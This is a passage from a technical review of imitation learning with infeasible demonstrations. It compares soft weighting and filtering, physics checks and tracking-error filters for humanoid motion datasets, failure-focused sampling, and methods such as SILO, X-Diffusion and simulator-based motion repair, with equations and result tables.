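A filter is a weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1. In *Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations*, Wang, Xu and Du (2021) offer both a binary weight that selects demonstrations according to GAIL's own reward and a soft alternative. Soft weights keep demonstrations that the learner can almost reproduce, which a filter would discard, but if infeasible demonstrations are numerous, their combined weight can exceed that of the feasible ones.

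If 100 nearly feasible demonstrations have weight 1 and 1,000 far-from-feasible ones have weight 0.1, and all are equally long, each group has a total weight of 100. Half of the training samples therefore still come from the far-from-feasible group. The swimmer data that Cao, Hao and colleagues used for the f-MDP has the same ratio of nearly feasible to far-from-feasible demonstrations.

The effective sample size shows how much data a set of weights leaves:

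$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(100 + 100)^2}{100 + 10} \approx 364.$$

A weighted average over these 1,100 demonstrations is about as precise as a plain average over 364, if the demonstrations are independent and have equal variance.

| Weight of a far demonstration | Share of samples from the far group | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 91% | 1,100 |
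| 0.1 | 50% | 364 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 121 |
| 0 (filter) | 0% | 100 |

A larger effective sample size is not necessarily better. Without any weighting it is 1,100, but 91% of the learner's training is then on movements it cannot make. The number is most useful for detecting when the weights have left too little data. In Cao and Sadigh's swimmer mixture, perfect scores would leave an effective size of about 10.

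So low-scoring demonstrations may still carry too much weight as a group, and their total weight is worth checking before training. A sensible compromise is to set the weight to 0 below some score and increase it gradually above that. The inverse-model score already does this through its upper threshold $d_{\max}$. The f-MDP score never reaches 0, so whether the far group's weight is negligible depends on the choice of $\sigma$ in its formula.

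### Weighting the loss or the sampling

A weight can multiply a transition's loss, or it can set how often training draws that transition. Both methods give the same average loss up to a constant factor, but they differ in noise. If 100 transitions are drawn uniformly from the 1,100 demonstrations above, about 9 come from the near group and carry half of the total weight, so the batch is only as informative as 33 equally weighted transitions. If the weights determine the sampling, about 50 of the 100 come from the near group, and all count equally.

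The noise gets worse when useful data is rare. In a dataset that is 1% optimal, a pair with full confidence has a weight of $r/\alpha = 100$, and a single one can dominate a batch. Cao and Sadigh chose sampling because large weights in the loss can make training numerically unstable. They draw each transition $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j},$$

which also lets them use any imitation method afterwards without changing its loss. Sampling does not add information, however. The learner sees the same few good demonstrations again and again and may overfit to them.

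The constant factor matters in adversarial training, where the loss balances the demonstrations against the learner's own transitions. Weighting the demonstrations in the loss reduces their total influence, here to 18% of what it was. Sampling them by weight keeps that total fixed and only redistributes it, so each far transition is still drawn 55% as often as it would be without weights, although its score is 0.1. Dividing the loss weights by their average has the same effect as sampling, and 2IWIL does this when it divides by $\alpha$.

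Weighting the loss is more convenient when the weights change during training. CAIL depends on loss weights because it adjusts each one by its effect on the loss. Sampling is safer when the scores are computed once and then fixed.

### Whole demonstrations or single steps

Cao and Sadigh give every transition in a demonstration the same weight. They concede that this does not emphasise the most important transitions, but argue that these recur in many high-scoring demonstrations, so their sampling probabilities add up. This argument is weaker when only ten demonstrations are good, or when a key movement appears only in demonstrations whose other parts the learner cannot reproduce. Sampling single transitions also favours long demonstrations, since one with 500 steps supplies five times as many samples as one with 100 steps and the same score.

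Weighting each step separately can preserve the good parts of a flawed demonstration. 2IWIL, CAIL and WGAIL weight individual state-action pairs, and Takebayashi and colleagues weight individual transitions. However, this can leave gaps in what the learner is taught. If the planar arm learns only from the feasible steps of a route around the books, it may learn how to approach the side of the stack and how to set the book down behind it, but not how to get from one to the other.

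*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* combines the two levels. Every step whose feasibility $f_t$ reaches a threshold $\kappa$ gets a step value of 1, and every other step gets 0. A separate value for the whole episode is 0 if the longest unbroken run of zeros is too long, and 1 otherwise. The weight of a step is the product

$$w_t = e^{\text{episode}} \cdot e_t^{\text{step}}.$$

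With a limit of 10 infeasible steps in a row, a 100-step demonstration with five in a row loses only those five steps, but one with 30 in a row is dropped entirely, including its 70 feasible steps.

The choice also depends on the score. Returns and feasibility scores from replay apply to whole demonstrations, whereas scores from a discriminator or a reconstruction model can be used directly as step weights. To combine feasibility with optimality, one can multiply each step's feasibility by the optimality of its demonstration, though none of the experiments above tested this.

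## Telling hard demonstrations from impossible ones

The learner fails at both hard and impossible demonstrations, but training should give more weight to the hard ones and less to the impossible ones. Much of the evidence on telling them apart comes from humanoid robots that learn to track recorded human motion. Researchers in this field routinely filter their recordings before training, and several groups have measured the effect of filtering on thousands of clips.

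At every step, a tracking policy receives the pose it should reach next, and it is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for getting close to that pose. The reward resembles the f-MDP's, but here tracking is the goal and not just a way to score demonstrations. The trained policy should also follow motions outside its training data. Most of the experiments below use the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, and many use AMASS, a collection of 15 motion-capture datasets.

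### From human motion to robot motion

A robot's limbs differ from a person's in length and range of movement, so software first has to translate each recording into poses for the robot. This step, called retargeting, can make a motion that was easy for the person infeasible for the robot.

*PHUMA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares several retargeting methods. Standard inverse kinematics scales the human skeleton to the robot's size and looks for joint angles that put the hands and feet in the right places. Because the proportions still differ, the robot appears to walk on a tightrope. A shape-adaptive method first reshapes a model of the human body to match the robot, which preserves the style of the motion but lets the feet sink into the floor. The penetration stayed within a centimetre in only 15% of frames. The paper's own method, PhySINK, adds penalties for exceeding the joint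 limits, for feet leaving the floor when they should touch it, and for feet sliding. With PhySINK, 97% of frames met the same limit on penetration.

Policies trained on the same AMASS recordings succeeded on 52.8% of test motions when the recordings were retargeted with inverse kinematics, 76.2% with the shape-adaptive method and 79.5% with PhySINK. The test motions were also retargeted with PhySINK, which probably favoured that method. Still, a clip that looks impossible to reproduce may only need better retargeting.

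### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filters are hand-written rules that remove clips by keyword, such as "stairs", or by a limit on a quantity such as hip height. ExBody, an earlier method, selected motions by their text labels, but a label like "dance" covers both gentle swaying and leaps.

Physics checks test the retargeted motion itself for common violations such as floating (both feet stay off the ground for too long), foot sliding, floor penetration, and joint speeds above the motors' limits. They need no trained policy, and they catch recording errors as well as movements beyond the robot's abilities.

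The third filter trains a policy on all the clips and removes the ones it tracks worst. *ExBody2* (Ji, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant in H2O, an earlier humanoid control system, that simulates the motions with a human-shaped avatar. The paper objects that the avatar can perform motions the real robot cannot. Simulating the robot itself avoids this problem, but which clips are removed still depends on how well the policy has learned.

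### How strict a tracking-error filter should be

Ji and colleagues trained a base policy on 1,919 motion-capture sequences from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), including push-ups, rolls on the ground and somersaults. They then gave each sequence $s$ the error

$$e(s) = 0.1\,E_{\text{key}}(s) + 0.9\,E_{\text{dof}}(s),$$

where $E_{\text{key}}$ is the average distance in metres between points on the robot's lower body and their targets, and $E_{\text{dof}}$ is the average error of the joint angles in radians. The measure concentrates on the lower body, where balance problems arise, so an unusual arm movement does not disqualify a sequence. With errors of 0.12 metres and 0.15 radians, $e(s)$ is 0.147. With 0.16 radians it is 0.156, and a threshold of 0.15 would remove the sequence.

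They continued training the base policy on the sequences below each of five thresholds, from 0.075 to 0.175, and tested every resulting policy on the full dataset. The best threshold was 0.15, the second loosest. Stricter thresholds left mainly static and simple motions, so the policy handled other motions badly. The loosest threshold let in unstable motions that made training less effective.

In simulation, filtering reduced the joint-angle error from 0.136 to 0.108 radians, with about the same improvement on the real robot. The filtered policies started from the base policy, so some of this gain may come from longer training, unless the base policy was also trained for longer. The error in the robot's speed rose slightly, from 0.279 to 0.293 metres per second. Ji and colleagues think this is because the full dataset contains a wider range of speeds, in which case even a well-chosen filter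 would have removed some useful data.

They had reached the idea by comparing hand-picked datasets. The first had 50 mostly static actions, the second had 250 actions with more arm gestures, running and small jumps, and the third was the full collection. When tested on the full collection, the policy trained on 250 actions had the lowest joint-angle error, 0.115 radians, compared with 0.134 for the policy trained on 50 actions and 0.129 for the one trained on the full collection. But the policy trained on the full collection tracked speed best, and all three tracked body position almost equally well.

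### Physics checks on internet video

Lee and colleagues filtered Humanoid-X, which contains 231 hours of motion reconstructed mostly from internet videos. Such reconstructions often jitter or float because the software misjudges where the person is in space. They cut the motions into four-second clips, so that one bad moment would not cost a whole recording, and applied four checks:

- The jerk of the body's root, which is the rate at which its acceleration changes, must stay below 50 metres per second cubed.
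- A foot-contact score, which averages how fully the best-placed heel or toe touches the ground in each frame, must exceed 0.6.
- The pelvis must stay between 0.6 and 1.5 metres above the ground.
- The pelvis must stay within 6 centimetres of the area that the feet support, and the lower spine within 11.

The table gives the percentage of test motions that a policy completed without straying more than 15 centimetres from the target. All the clips went through the shape-adaptive retargeting without the added physics penalties, so the differences come from the filters.

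| Checks applied | Hours left | Held-out PHUMA clips | New videos | Vertical motions in new videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 231 | 50.6 | 39.1 | 23.0 |
| Jerk only | 141 | 83.0 | 77.6 | 62.8 |
| Foot contact only | 123 | 82.9 | 78.2 | 61.7 |
| Pelvis height only | 136 | 80.6 | 74.0 | 61.7 |
| Balance only | 110 | 81.3 | 74.8 | 54.3 |
| All four | 62 | 87.0 | 79.6 | 59.6 |

With about a quarter of the data, success rose from 50.6% to 87.0% on the held-out clips and doubled on new videos. Any one check alone produced most of the improvement, probably because a badly reconstructed clip tends to fail several of them.

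The held-out clips had all passed the four checks, so results on them don't measure how much the filter hurts performance on other kinds of motion. The new videos are a better test, and on them the four checks together were only 1.4 points better than foot contact alone. On vertical motions, a group that presumably includes squats and jumps, the four together did slightly worse than three of the checks did alone. The percentages fit a group of 94 clips, so this difference is only two or three clips. The balance check did worst on this group, perhaps because the hips move behind the feet in a squat, so the check removes good examples. In a separate test with a looser success limit of half a metre, leaving out any one check lowered performance on both test sets, and leaving out foot contact lowered it most.

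Lee and colleagues say that some of their limits also exclude motions outside the dataset's scope, such as sitting, so a clip that fails the height check may still be feasible. They prefer physics checks to a tracking-error filter because a policy can fail at a feasible motion that is unlike its training data.

Quantity still mattered once the data was clean. Adding filtered video to a base of motion capture raised success on the held-out clips from 82.2% to 94.6%, although the first third of the video brought no improvement.

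### Small, carefully chosen datasets

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *EGM*, compared two training sets drawn from AMASS and LaFAN1, a smaller motion-capture collection. For the smaller set, they selected 674 varied, high-quality motions (4.08 hours) by hand. To make the larger set of 10,393 motions (27.47 hours), they removed clips by rules, then removed those that a policy trained on the 674 motions tracked worst.

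On a third dataset, the policy trained on the small set had an average position error of 31.1 millimetres, compared with 33.6 ± 1.9 millimetres for the large set. The advantage is modest given that spread, but the small set also gave lower errors in velocity and acceleration. Training on the large set first and then on the small one gave a position error of 31.8 millimetres.

Yang and colleagues blame redundancy, such as dozens of identical walks, and leftover retargeting errors. Their filter may also have contributed. A policy trained on only 674 motions will track unfamiliar ones badly, so the filter probably removed some of the feasible clips that would have added most to the small set.

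Guan, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *LIMMT*, automate the choice of a small dataset. Their method filters the clips for feasibility, and then selects for diversity with a slight preference for vigorous motion. It first discards clips shorter than half a second and those that exceed the joint-speed limits by more than 0.05 radians per second. Each remaining clip gets the physics score

$$S_{\text{phy}} = 100 - \sum_i w_i L_i,$$

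where the penalties $L_i$ measure floating, foot sliding, floor penetration, excess joint speed, jerk and collisions between the robot's own limbs. Clips that score at least 90 stay.

Each weight $w_i$ depends on a boundary value for that violation. Floating, sliding or penetration at its boundary deducts about ten points, so exceeding any one of these boundaries is enough to fail a clip. Joint speed, jerk or self-collision at its boundary deducts only about one point. Mild penalties add up, so a clip can score below 90 without a severe violation, contrary to what Guan and colleagues claim. For example, a clip that floats in 30% of its frames loses 7.3 points, and a sliding value of 2.0 deducts another 3.4. The clip scores 89.3 and fails, although both values are below their boundaries of 0.41 and 5.87.

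To measure diversity, they train a network that describes each four-second window of motion by a set of waves. The strengths and frequencies of the waves, averaged over the clip, become its coordinates, so clips with a similar rhythm and intensity lie close together. Selection begins with the most vigorous clip and repeatedly adds the clip $u$ with the highest value of

$$0.99\,\hat{D}(u) + 0.01\,\hat{C}(u).$$

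$\hat{D}$ is the distance from $u$ to the nearest clip already chosen, and $\hat{C}$ ranks the clips by the speed and acceleration of their joints. Both range from 0 to 1, so a difference in $\hat{C}$ can outweigh a difference in $\hat{D}$ of at most about 0.01.

Guan and colleagues tested the result with two existing tracking methods, Any2Track and TWIST2, and trained ten policies for each setting. They defined success as completing the motion.

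| Training data | Any2Track: success | Any2Track: position error | TWIST2: success | TWIST2: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of AMASS | 94.2% | 39 mm | 82.5% | 36 mm |
| All clips that pass the physics filter | 95.4% | 34 mm | 84.3% | 31 mm |
| Selected 10% | 95.9% | 30 mm | 86.8% | 27 mm |
| Selected 3% | 95.6% | 30 mm | 86.1% | 27 mm |
| Random 3% | 83.8% | 159 mm | 64.9% | 263 mm |

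Less than an hour of selected motion gave better results than all of AMASS, while a random subset of the same size performed very badly. For Any2Track, the gain in success was only 1.4 points, or about two of the 140 test motions. The drop in position error is better evidence because it is much larger than the variation between runs.

*LIMMT* is inconsistent about whether the random 3% subset came from filtered data. The results table marks it as filtered, but the text describes it as a sample of the raw dataset, which would include infeasible clips. When Guan and colleagues skipped the physics filter but kept the rest of the selection, Any2Track still succeeded on 91.1% of motions with 3% of the data. Careful selection alone therefore explains a difference of 7.3 points if the random subset was raw, or 11.8 points if it was filtered. In either case, variety accounts for more of the gap than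 feasibility, which accounts for 4.5 points.

The same selection also helped on the PHUMA dataset, which Lee and colleagues had already cleaned. A policy trained on the selected 10% of PHUMA succeeded on 92.8% of the AMASS test motions, compared with 91.0% for a policy trained on the full dataset. On a real G1, the policy trained on the selected 10% of AMASS completed 34 of 40 trials and the full-data policy completed 31, but this difference is too small to show which policy is better.

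Large datasets can also produce a good tracker. SONIC, which other groups use as a reference point, learned from more than 700 hours of motion with very large computing resources. Selecting clips is most attractive when computing time is scarce or the available clips are repetitive.

### Why the most physically perfect motions are not the most useful

Guan and colleagues also tested whether a higher physics score makes a clip more useful. They grouped similar motions, ranked the clips within each group by score, and divided them into ten slices, so that every slice had a similar mix of motions. They then trained a separate policy on each slice.

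Training on the best-scoring slice gave a success rate of 94.6%, about the same as the full dataset. The slice between 60% and 70% of the way down the ranking gave 96.3%, the highest of all, and the worst slice gave 92.2%. Guan and colleagues explain that motions with near-perfect scores are often cautious or static, so the policy learns little from them about moving dynamically.

The best slice's 96.3% also exceeds the 95.9% that the full method achieved with a similar amount of data. The best of ten slices will score high partly by luck, but the result still suggests that much of the benefit came from avoiding clips that were broken or too easy. The worst slice was only two points below the full dataset, so most of its clips were probably still usable.

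This result is evidence against weights that keep rising with feasibility, because they would favour the top slice over the one that trained the best policy. A physics score works better as a lenient pass mark, with the clips that pass weighted by other properties. The exact pass mark seems to matter little, since success varied only between 80.8% and 82.5% at thresholds of 80, 85, 90, 95 and 99, with no clear trend.

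In another test, Guan and colleagues removed the worst 10% of clips according to one violation at a time. They report these changes in performance, presumably in percentage points of success:

| Worst 10% removed by | Change |
|---|---|
| Floating | +2.6 |
| Foot sliding | +1.0 |
| Floor penetration | −0.2 |
| Jerk | −0.6 |
| Excess joint speed | −2.8 |
| Self-collision | −3.0 |

Removing floating clips helped, because training can't make a robot hover. Removing the fastest clips hurt about as much as removing the floating ones helped, even though a robot can't move its joints faster than its motors allow. The fast clips are nearly feasible, since a tracking policy can follow them slightly too slowly and still learn to run or kick. They also contain movements that slower clips lack.

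According to the table, removing clips with self-collisions did more harm than any other filter, but according to the text, the effect of collisions is negligible. Their weight is described as medium, yet it is among the lightest in effect, which agrees with the table. Neither version supports removing these clips to improve tracking, though a designer might still do so to protect the hardware.

### Training more on the failures

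Many trackers do the opposite and train more on the clips they fail to track. Perpetual Humanoid Control (PHC), a tracker for simulated characters, trains a network on the whole dataset, then trains further networks on the clips the first one fails to track, which is called hard-example mining. GMT, a tracker for the G1, adjusts how often it samples each clip based on how well the policy tracks it.

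Yang and colleagues refined this idea for *EGM*. They divide all motions into one-second pieces, so that a difficult moment in a long recording gets as much attention as a short difficult clip. Each piece has a running average of its tracking error, and pieces with larger errors supply more of the starting points for practice. In outline, piece $i$ of $N$ has the probability

$$p_i = \frac{u}{N} + (1-u)\,\frac{e_i^{\,k}}{\sum_j e_j^{\,k}},$$

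where $e_i$ is its error, $u$ is the share of practice spread evenly over all pieces, and $k$ controls how strongly the rest favours large errors. Training starts close to even sampling and gradually concentrates on the difficult pieces.

On 49 hours of unseen motion, this sampling reduced the average position error from 71.0 to 57.4 millimetres. Without the gradual schedule, the error was 62.2 millimetres. A climbing sequence, the rarest type of motion in the data, received the most practice, followed by running and hurdling.

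Yang and colleagues therefore treated a large tracking error as a reason to remove a clip from their larger dataset, but as a reason to practise it more in their smaller one. The second use was safer because they had already screened the smaller dataset by hand.

Without screening, error-driven sampling can waste most of the training. Suppose a dataset has three clips. The robot tracks a walk with an error of 0.05 and a cartwheel, which it could learn, with an error of 0.20. The third clip shows a person sitting on a chair that the simulation lacks, and its error is 0.25. With $u = 0.2$ and $k = 1$, the chair clip gets 47% of the practice and the cartwheel 39%. As the cartwheel's error falls to 0.08, the chair clip's share rises to 59%, because its error cannot fall. A tracking-error filter with a threshold of 0.15 would have removed the chair clip at the start, but it would have removed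 the cartwheel too.

Recent systems combine the two practices in sequence. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, first remove unsuitable clips, leaving 12,175 motions. During training they replay badly tracked clips, and badly tracked moments within clips, more often, but still sample partly at an even rate. *SP-HLM* (2026), a system for humanoids that walk and handle objects, likewise mixes sampling that favours failures with even sampling. Even sampling ensures that training still covers motions the policy already does well.

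### How many failures are only hard

Evidence from several trackers suggests that many failures disappear with better or longer training. *CLoSD* (2024), which uses a simplified PHC to control simulated characters, reports that PHC can track 99% of AMASS and that a single network trained for longer does about as well as PHC's several networks. Most of the clips that an early network fails to track must therefore be hard rather than impossible, at least for a character with a human build.

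The 99% figure is based on a generous standard that allows any joint to be up to half a metre from its target. One of Lee and colleagues' G1 policies succeeded on 90.2% of motions by that standard, but on 76.2% with a limit of 15 centimetres. Anyone who filters demonstrations by whether a policy fails on them therefore has to decide how closely the robot needs to follow the motion.

The training method can matter as much as the length of training. In *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 policy to get up after falling. They started some of the simulated robots in random unstable poses and gave them a gentle upward pull, which they gradually withdrew. Success on motions that involve contact with the ground rose from 70.5% to 90.1%, while success on ordinary motion capture hardly changed.

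The failure rate on ground motions fell from 29.5% to 9.9% after the change, so at least 19.6 points of the original rate were due to the policy. If a filter had removed every ground motion that the earlier policy failed, about two thirds of the removed motions would have been feasible. The existing trackers GMT and Any2Track succeeded on only 48.9% and 41.2% of the same motions, so a filter based on either would have removed even more feasible ones. Lee and colleagues' height check would also exclude many of these motions, because the pelvis comes close to the floor.

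Yang and colleagues found that the order of training had a similar effect. The position error on the same motions was 110 millimetres when they introduced strict rewards, random disturbances and rough terrain from the beginning, and 57 millimetres when they began with an easier stage. A tracking-error threshold chosen for one of these policies would be meaningless for the other.

A general policy may also fail at a motion because it has to learn too many others. *Extreme-RGMT* (2026) describes adding highly dynamic motions to a general tracker without losing its breadth as a key remaining challenge. To address this problem, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned their general policy on small groups of similar motions. On the hardest group, the fine-tuned policy had a joint-angle error of 0.105 radians, compared with 0.118 for the general policy. A policy trained from scratch on the same group, with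 the same total amount of training, had an error of 0.119. Starting from the general policy therefore helped, and failure from scratch would have been poor evidence that a motion was impossible.

Specialists lose some of the general policy's breadth. On the hardest group, the specialist tracked speed less well, and Ji and colleagues had no smooth way to switch between specialists during a performance. But a specialist can still be used to test feasibility, because the test only requires the robot to do the motion.

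### A procedure for deciding

These results favour starting with checks that do not depend on the policy and leaving removal for poor tracking until last.

1. Run physics checks on the retargeted clips. Be strict about floating and foot sliding, and lenient about joint speed and jerk. Watch a sample of the clips that fail, because the cause may be the retargeting, and repairing a motion can be better than deleting it. Remove clips that depend on a missing object, such as a chair, or add the object to the simulation.
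2. Train a general policy on everything that passes, with extra practice on badly tracked clips and an even share for the rest. Cap the practice that any one clip can receive, so that an impossible clip missed by the checks cannot take over.
3. Record each clip's error at several points during training. If an error falls from 0.30 to 0.12, the clip was hard and training should continue. If it falls only to 0.29 after plenty of practice, the clip needs a closer look. A constant error means little if the policy has rarely practised the clip.
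4. Group the remaining failures by type of motion and fine-tune a copy of the general policy on each group. If a specialist succeeds, the motion is feasible, and the general policy needs more capacity or a better training schedule. If it gets close without succeeding, the clip is nearly feasible and can stay, perhaps with a lower weight.
5. Remove the clips on which the specialist also fails badly, and keep a list of them for a later audit.

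The procedure cannot prove that a motion is impossible, since training with another reward or for longer might still succeed. But it is less likely to remove a feasible motion than a single threshold on the first policy's errors would be.

Most research groups have enough compute for the extra training. In Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's setup, a full run with more than 11,000 motions takes about 25 hours on one graphics card, and fine-tuning on a small group of motions should take less. If that is still too much, a tracking-error filter is a reasonable shortcut, as long as its threshold is loose and the test set includes the kinds of motion it removes.

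## Using what an infeasible demonstration still shows

A demonstration may be worth keeping even if every specialist fails on it. The three-joint arm cannot follow a quick swing around the stack, but the recording still shows that the book belongs in the gap and that the other books should stay where they are. Giving the swing a low weight makes the arm copy the impossible route less, but does not extract this information. To use it, a method has to separate what depends on the demonstrator's body from what does not. Researchers have tried skipping the unreachable states, blurring the actions, keeping only the motion of the handled object, repairing the motion in a simulator, and inferring the reward the demonstrator was pursuing.

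### Following only the reachable states

Often only part of a demonstration is infeasible for the learner, and the learner can skip that part. *To Follow or not to Follow* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this, SILO, which trains two policies together by reinforcement learning. The meta policy picks one of the next five frames of the demonstration as a target. The low-level policy then acts until the state is within 2 centimetres of that target, and the meta policy picks again. The meta policy receives a reward of 1 for each target reached. If the low-level policy fails to reach a target, the attempt ends.

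Suppose a demonstration pushes a block through ten positions, and an obstacle now covers positions 4, 5 and 6. A learner that tries to follow every frame earns 3 points and gets stuck. One that goes straight from position 3 to position 7 earns 7 points, the most available. Going from 3 to 8 would earn only 6, so unnecessary skipping lowers the score. With a window of five frames, the policy can skip at most four in a row. When a task required skipping five to nine frames, Lee and colleagues widened the window to ten, and training took about 2,000 steps longer.

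The demonstration does not show how to get from position 3 to position 7, so the low-level policy has to learn this by trial and error. At first it reaches no targets, and every frame looks unreachable. To get past this stage, SILO uses hindsight experience replay, which treats the state the learner reached as if it had been the target, so the policy can also learn from failed attempts.

The table compares SILO with a learner that always aims for the next frame and another that picks a random frame from the window. Success means reaching the last frame. The figures in brackets are the share of frames reached.

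| Task | Next frame | Random frame | SILO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block past a new obstacle | 0% (42%) | 13% (17%) | 70% (50%) |
| Moving a block with a shorter reach than the demonstrator's | 0% (68%) | 23% (57%) | 95% (81%) |
| Assembling furniture | 0% (30%) | 10% (20%) | 40% (41%) |
| Pushing a block with a real arm | not tested | 10% (20%) | 25% (50%) |

In the first task, the learner that aimed for the next frame reached almost as many frames as SILO but never got to the end, so resemblance to the demonstration did not reliably indicate success. In the second task, 96% of the two simpler learners' failures came from choosing a frame outside the arm's reach, which suggests SILO's advantage lies mainly in its choice of targets. The result on the real arm is weak evidence because it is only 5 successes in 20 trials against 2. The simulated figures are not very precise either. SILO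 succeeded in 87% of the pushing trials with 10 training demonstrations instead of 20, which probably reflects variation between training runs more than any benefit from less data.

The state description the two bodies share has to show progress in the task. Here it was mainly the position of the object. When a network estimated that position from camera images, the pushing task failed because small errors made targets near the obstacle unreachable. The learner also needs another way to get past the part of the demonstration it skips. The three-joint arm could skip the frames that leave its plane only because it could lift the book over the stack instead. SILO also cannot detect whether a skipped frame mattered, so if the demonstrator dips a brush into a pot the learner cannot reach, the learner may go on to paint with a dry brush.

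### Learning only the coarse shape

A diffusion policy is a robot policy that produces a short sequence of actions by removing noise step by step. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to recorded action sequences, at levels from slight to overwhelming, and a network learns to remove it. In use, the policy starts from pure noise. The first steps determine the rough shape of the movement, and the last ones determine the details.

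Pace, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *X-DIFFUSION*, use this property to learn the rough shape from people and the details from the robot. If $A^k$ is an action sequence after $k$ steps of noise, the next step gives

$$A^{k+1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sqrt{1-\beta_k}\,A^k,\; \beta_k I\big),$$

which shrinks the sequence slightly and adds noise of variance $\beta_k$. After many steps, a share $\bar\alpha$ of the original signal's variance is left and noise makes up the rest.

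For example, a robot may have to grasp a pan from above while a person can also grasp it from the side. Suppose the two approaches differ in one number, −1 for the robot and 1 for the person. The best possible classifier would tell them apart 99.9% of the time at $\bar\alpha = 0.9$, 63% at $\bar\alpha = 0.1$, and only 54% at $\bar\alpha = 0.01$. A difference of the same size that lasts for 16 actions, such as moving towards the pan instead of away from it, is four times as easy to detect. At $\bar\alpha = 0.1$, the best classifier would still recognise it 91% of the time. Noise therefore hides brief differences in technique before it hides the overall direction of movement.

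To find the right amount of noise for each human sequence, Pace and colleagues train a classifier $c$ on equal numbers of human and robot sequences. It receives the noise level, the noised actions and the current state $s$, and estimates the probability that the actions came from the robot. The minimum indistinguishability step is the first noise level at which the classifier considers the robot at least as likely as the person:

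$$k^\star(A) = \min\{k : c(k, A^k, s) \ge 0.5\}.$$

The policy then trains on robot actions at every noise level but on a human sequence only from $k^\star$ upwards:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}\big[\ell(A^k)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{k \ge k^\star(A)\}\,\ell(A^k)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the error in removing the noise, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 100 noise levels, a grasp from above with $k^\star = 10$ would contribute at 91 of them. A grasp from the side with $k^\star = 70$ would contribute at only 31, all too noisy to show the side grasp itself.

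The classifier measures how closely an action resembles the robot's recorded actions, which doesn't establish whether the robot could perform it. If all the robot demonstrations approach the pan from the right, a feasible human approach from the left will get a high $k^\star$. Discriminator scores also fail to separate unfamiliar actions from impossible ones, and this is a real concern when there are only a few robot demonstrations. A smaller problem is that the classifier can misclassify a single noised copy by chance. Averaging over several copies would make $k^\star$ more reliable.

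Pace and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with a seven-joint Panda arm, including closing a drawer, putting a pan on a plate and hanging a mug on a rack. They used 5 robot demonstrations and 100 human ones for each task, and ran 10 trials of each policy per task. Two cameras tracked the person's hand, and software converted its pose into a gripper pose so that the human and robot actions had the same form.

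They also replayed the human demonstrations on the robot and discarded by hand the ones that failed, about half. A policy trained on the rest did better than one trained on all of them, so the infeasible actions did cause harm. X-Diffusion did better than manual filtering on all five tasks, which would happen about one time in 32 if the two methods were equally good. The size of its advantage is less certain with so few trials. Pace and colleagues report an average improvement of 16%, which would be 8 extra successes in 50 trials if they mean percentage points.

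Some of that improvement may not come from the infeasible half. Almost all the human demonstrations differed somewhat from how the robot moves, and X-Diffusion masks the details even of those that passed the replay, whereas the manual filter kept them. Running X-Diffusion on the filtered half alone would show how much the other half added. Human data also helped more on tasks that used more of it, such as the mug, than on tasks that used little, such as standing a bottle upright. So it helped most where it was already closest to what the robot could do.

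The noise level at which training switches from human to robot data may also matter. DemoDiffusion, an earlier method, uses a policy trained on human data to remove the first 60% of the noise and a policy trained on robot data to remove the rest. It performed only slightly better than training on the five robot demonstrations alone, perhaps because a fixed switch is too late for some movements and too early for others.

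### Keeping the object's motion and replacing the grasp

When a person pours from a can, the motion of the can matters more than the hand holding it. Zhai and colleagues, whose replay filter removed badly tracked videos, therefore keep the object's position and orientation over time and ignore the person's grasp, which a two-fingered gripper could not copy anyway.

The robot then needs its own grasp, which must allow the motion as well as hold the object firmly. In the paper's example, someone who takes hold of a door handle from below has a secure grip but can hardly turn the handle clockwise. The simulations that filter the videos also show which of the eight grasps allow each motion. A network learns to use a picture of the scene to predict the path and each grasp's chance of success. On the real robot, separate software proposes grasps that will hold the object, each proposal gets the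 score of the most similar of the eight grasps, and the robot uses the highest-scoring proposal.

Choosing the grasp mattered more than filtering the videos. With the 3D-model tracker, leaving out the filter reduced successes across the four tasks from 61 to 46 out of 80, while picking a stable grasp at random reduced them to 24. In the drawing task, random grasps succeeded in 1 of 20 trials and chosen grasps in 12. Many motions that look infeasible for a gripper may therefore be feasible with a different grasp.

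Success at some motions still depends on the arm. Zhai and colleagues trained separate policies for four commercial robot arms and tested them in simulation. All four arms completed every stirring test, but each completed only 6 to 11 of the 14 pouring tests, because pouring requires large rotations that come close to the limits of some arms.

The method assumes that the object is rigid, because a deformable object such as a towel has no single position and orientation. The simulator also fixes the object to the gripper as soon as they touch, so it does not test whether the object would slip. An object's path doesn't include force, so a robot that copied the path of a scouring pad might not press hard enough to clean anything.

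### Repairing the motion before training

The f-MDP policy follows each demonstration as closely as the learner's body allows. Cao and colleagues use only the distance between the resulting motion and the demonstration, but the learner can perform that motion, so it could replace the original demonstration in the training data.

*OmniTrack* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Unitree G1. A first policy follows retargeted human motions in a simulator. It receives information that the real robot lacks, such as its exact position and speed in the room, but must stay within the real motors' torque limits. Li and colleagues record the resulting motions and train a second policy, which uses only the robot's own sensors, to follow them.

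In the AMASS motions, some part of the robot penetrated the floor or another part of its body 67.7% of the time before the repair and never afterwards. Floating fell from 3.3% to zero. Both zeros are expected because the simulator enforces contact and gravity. The repair moved each joint an average of 16 millimetres from its original position in the AMASS motions and 21 millimetres in the LAFAN1 motions.

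Li and colleagues then compared policies trained on raw and repaired LAFAN1 clips while random pushes disturbed the simulated robot. They measured position errors as distances from the raw motions.

| Number of clips | Success, raw | Success, repaired | Error, raw | Error, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 98.1% | 40.9 mm | 38.2 mm |
| 20 | 91.5% | 94.1% | 48.0 mm | 42.9 mm |
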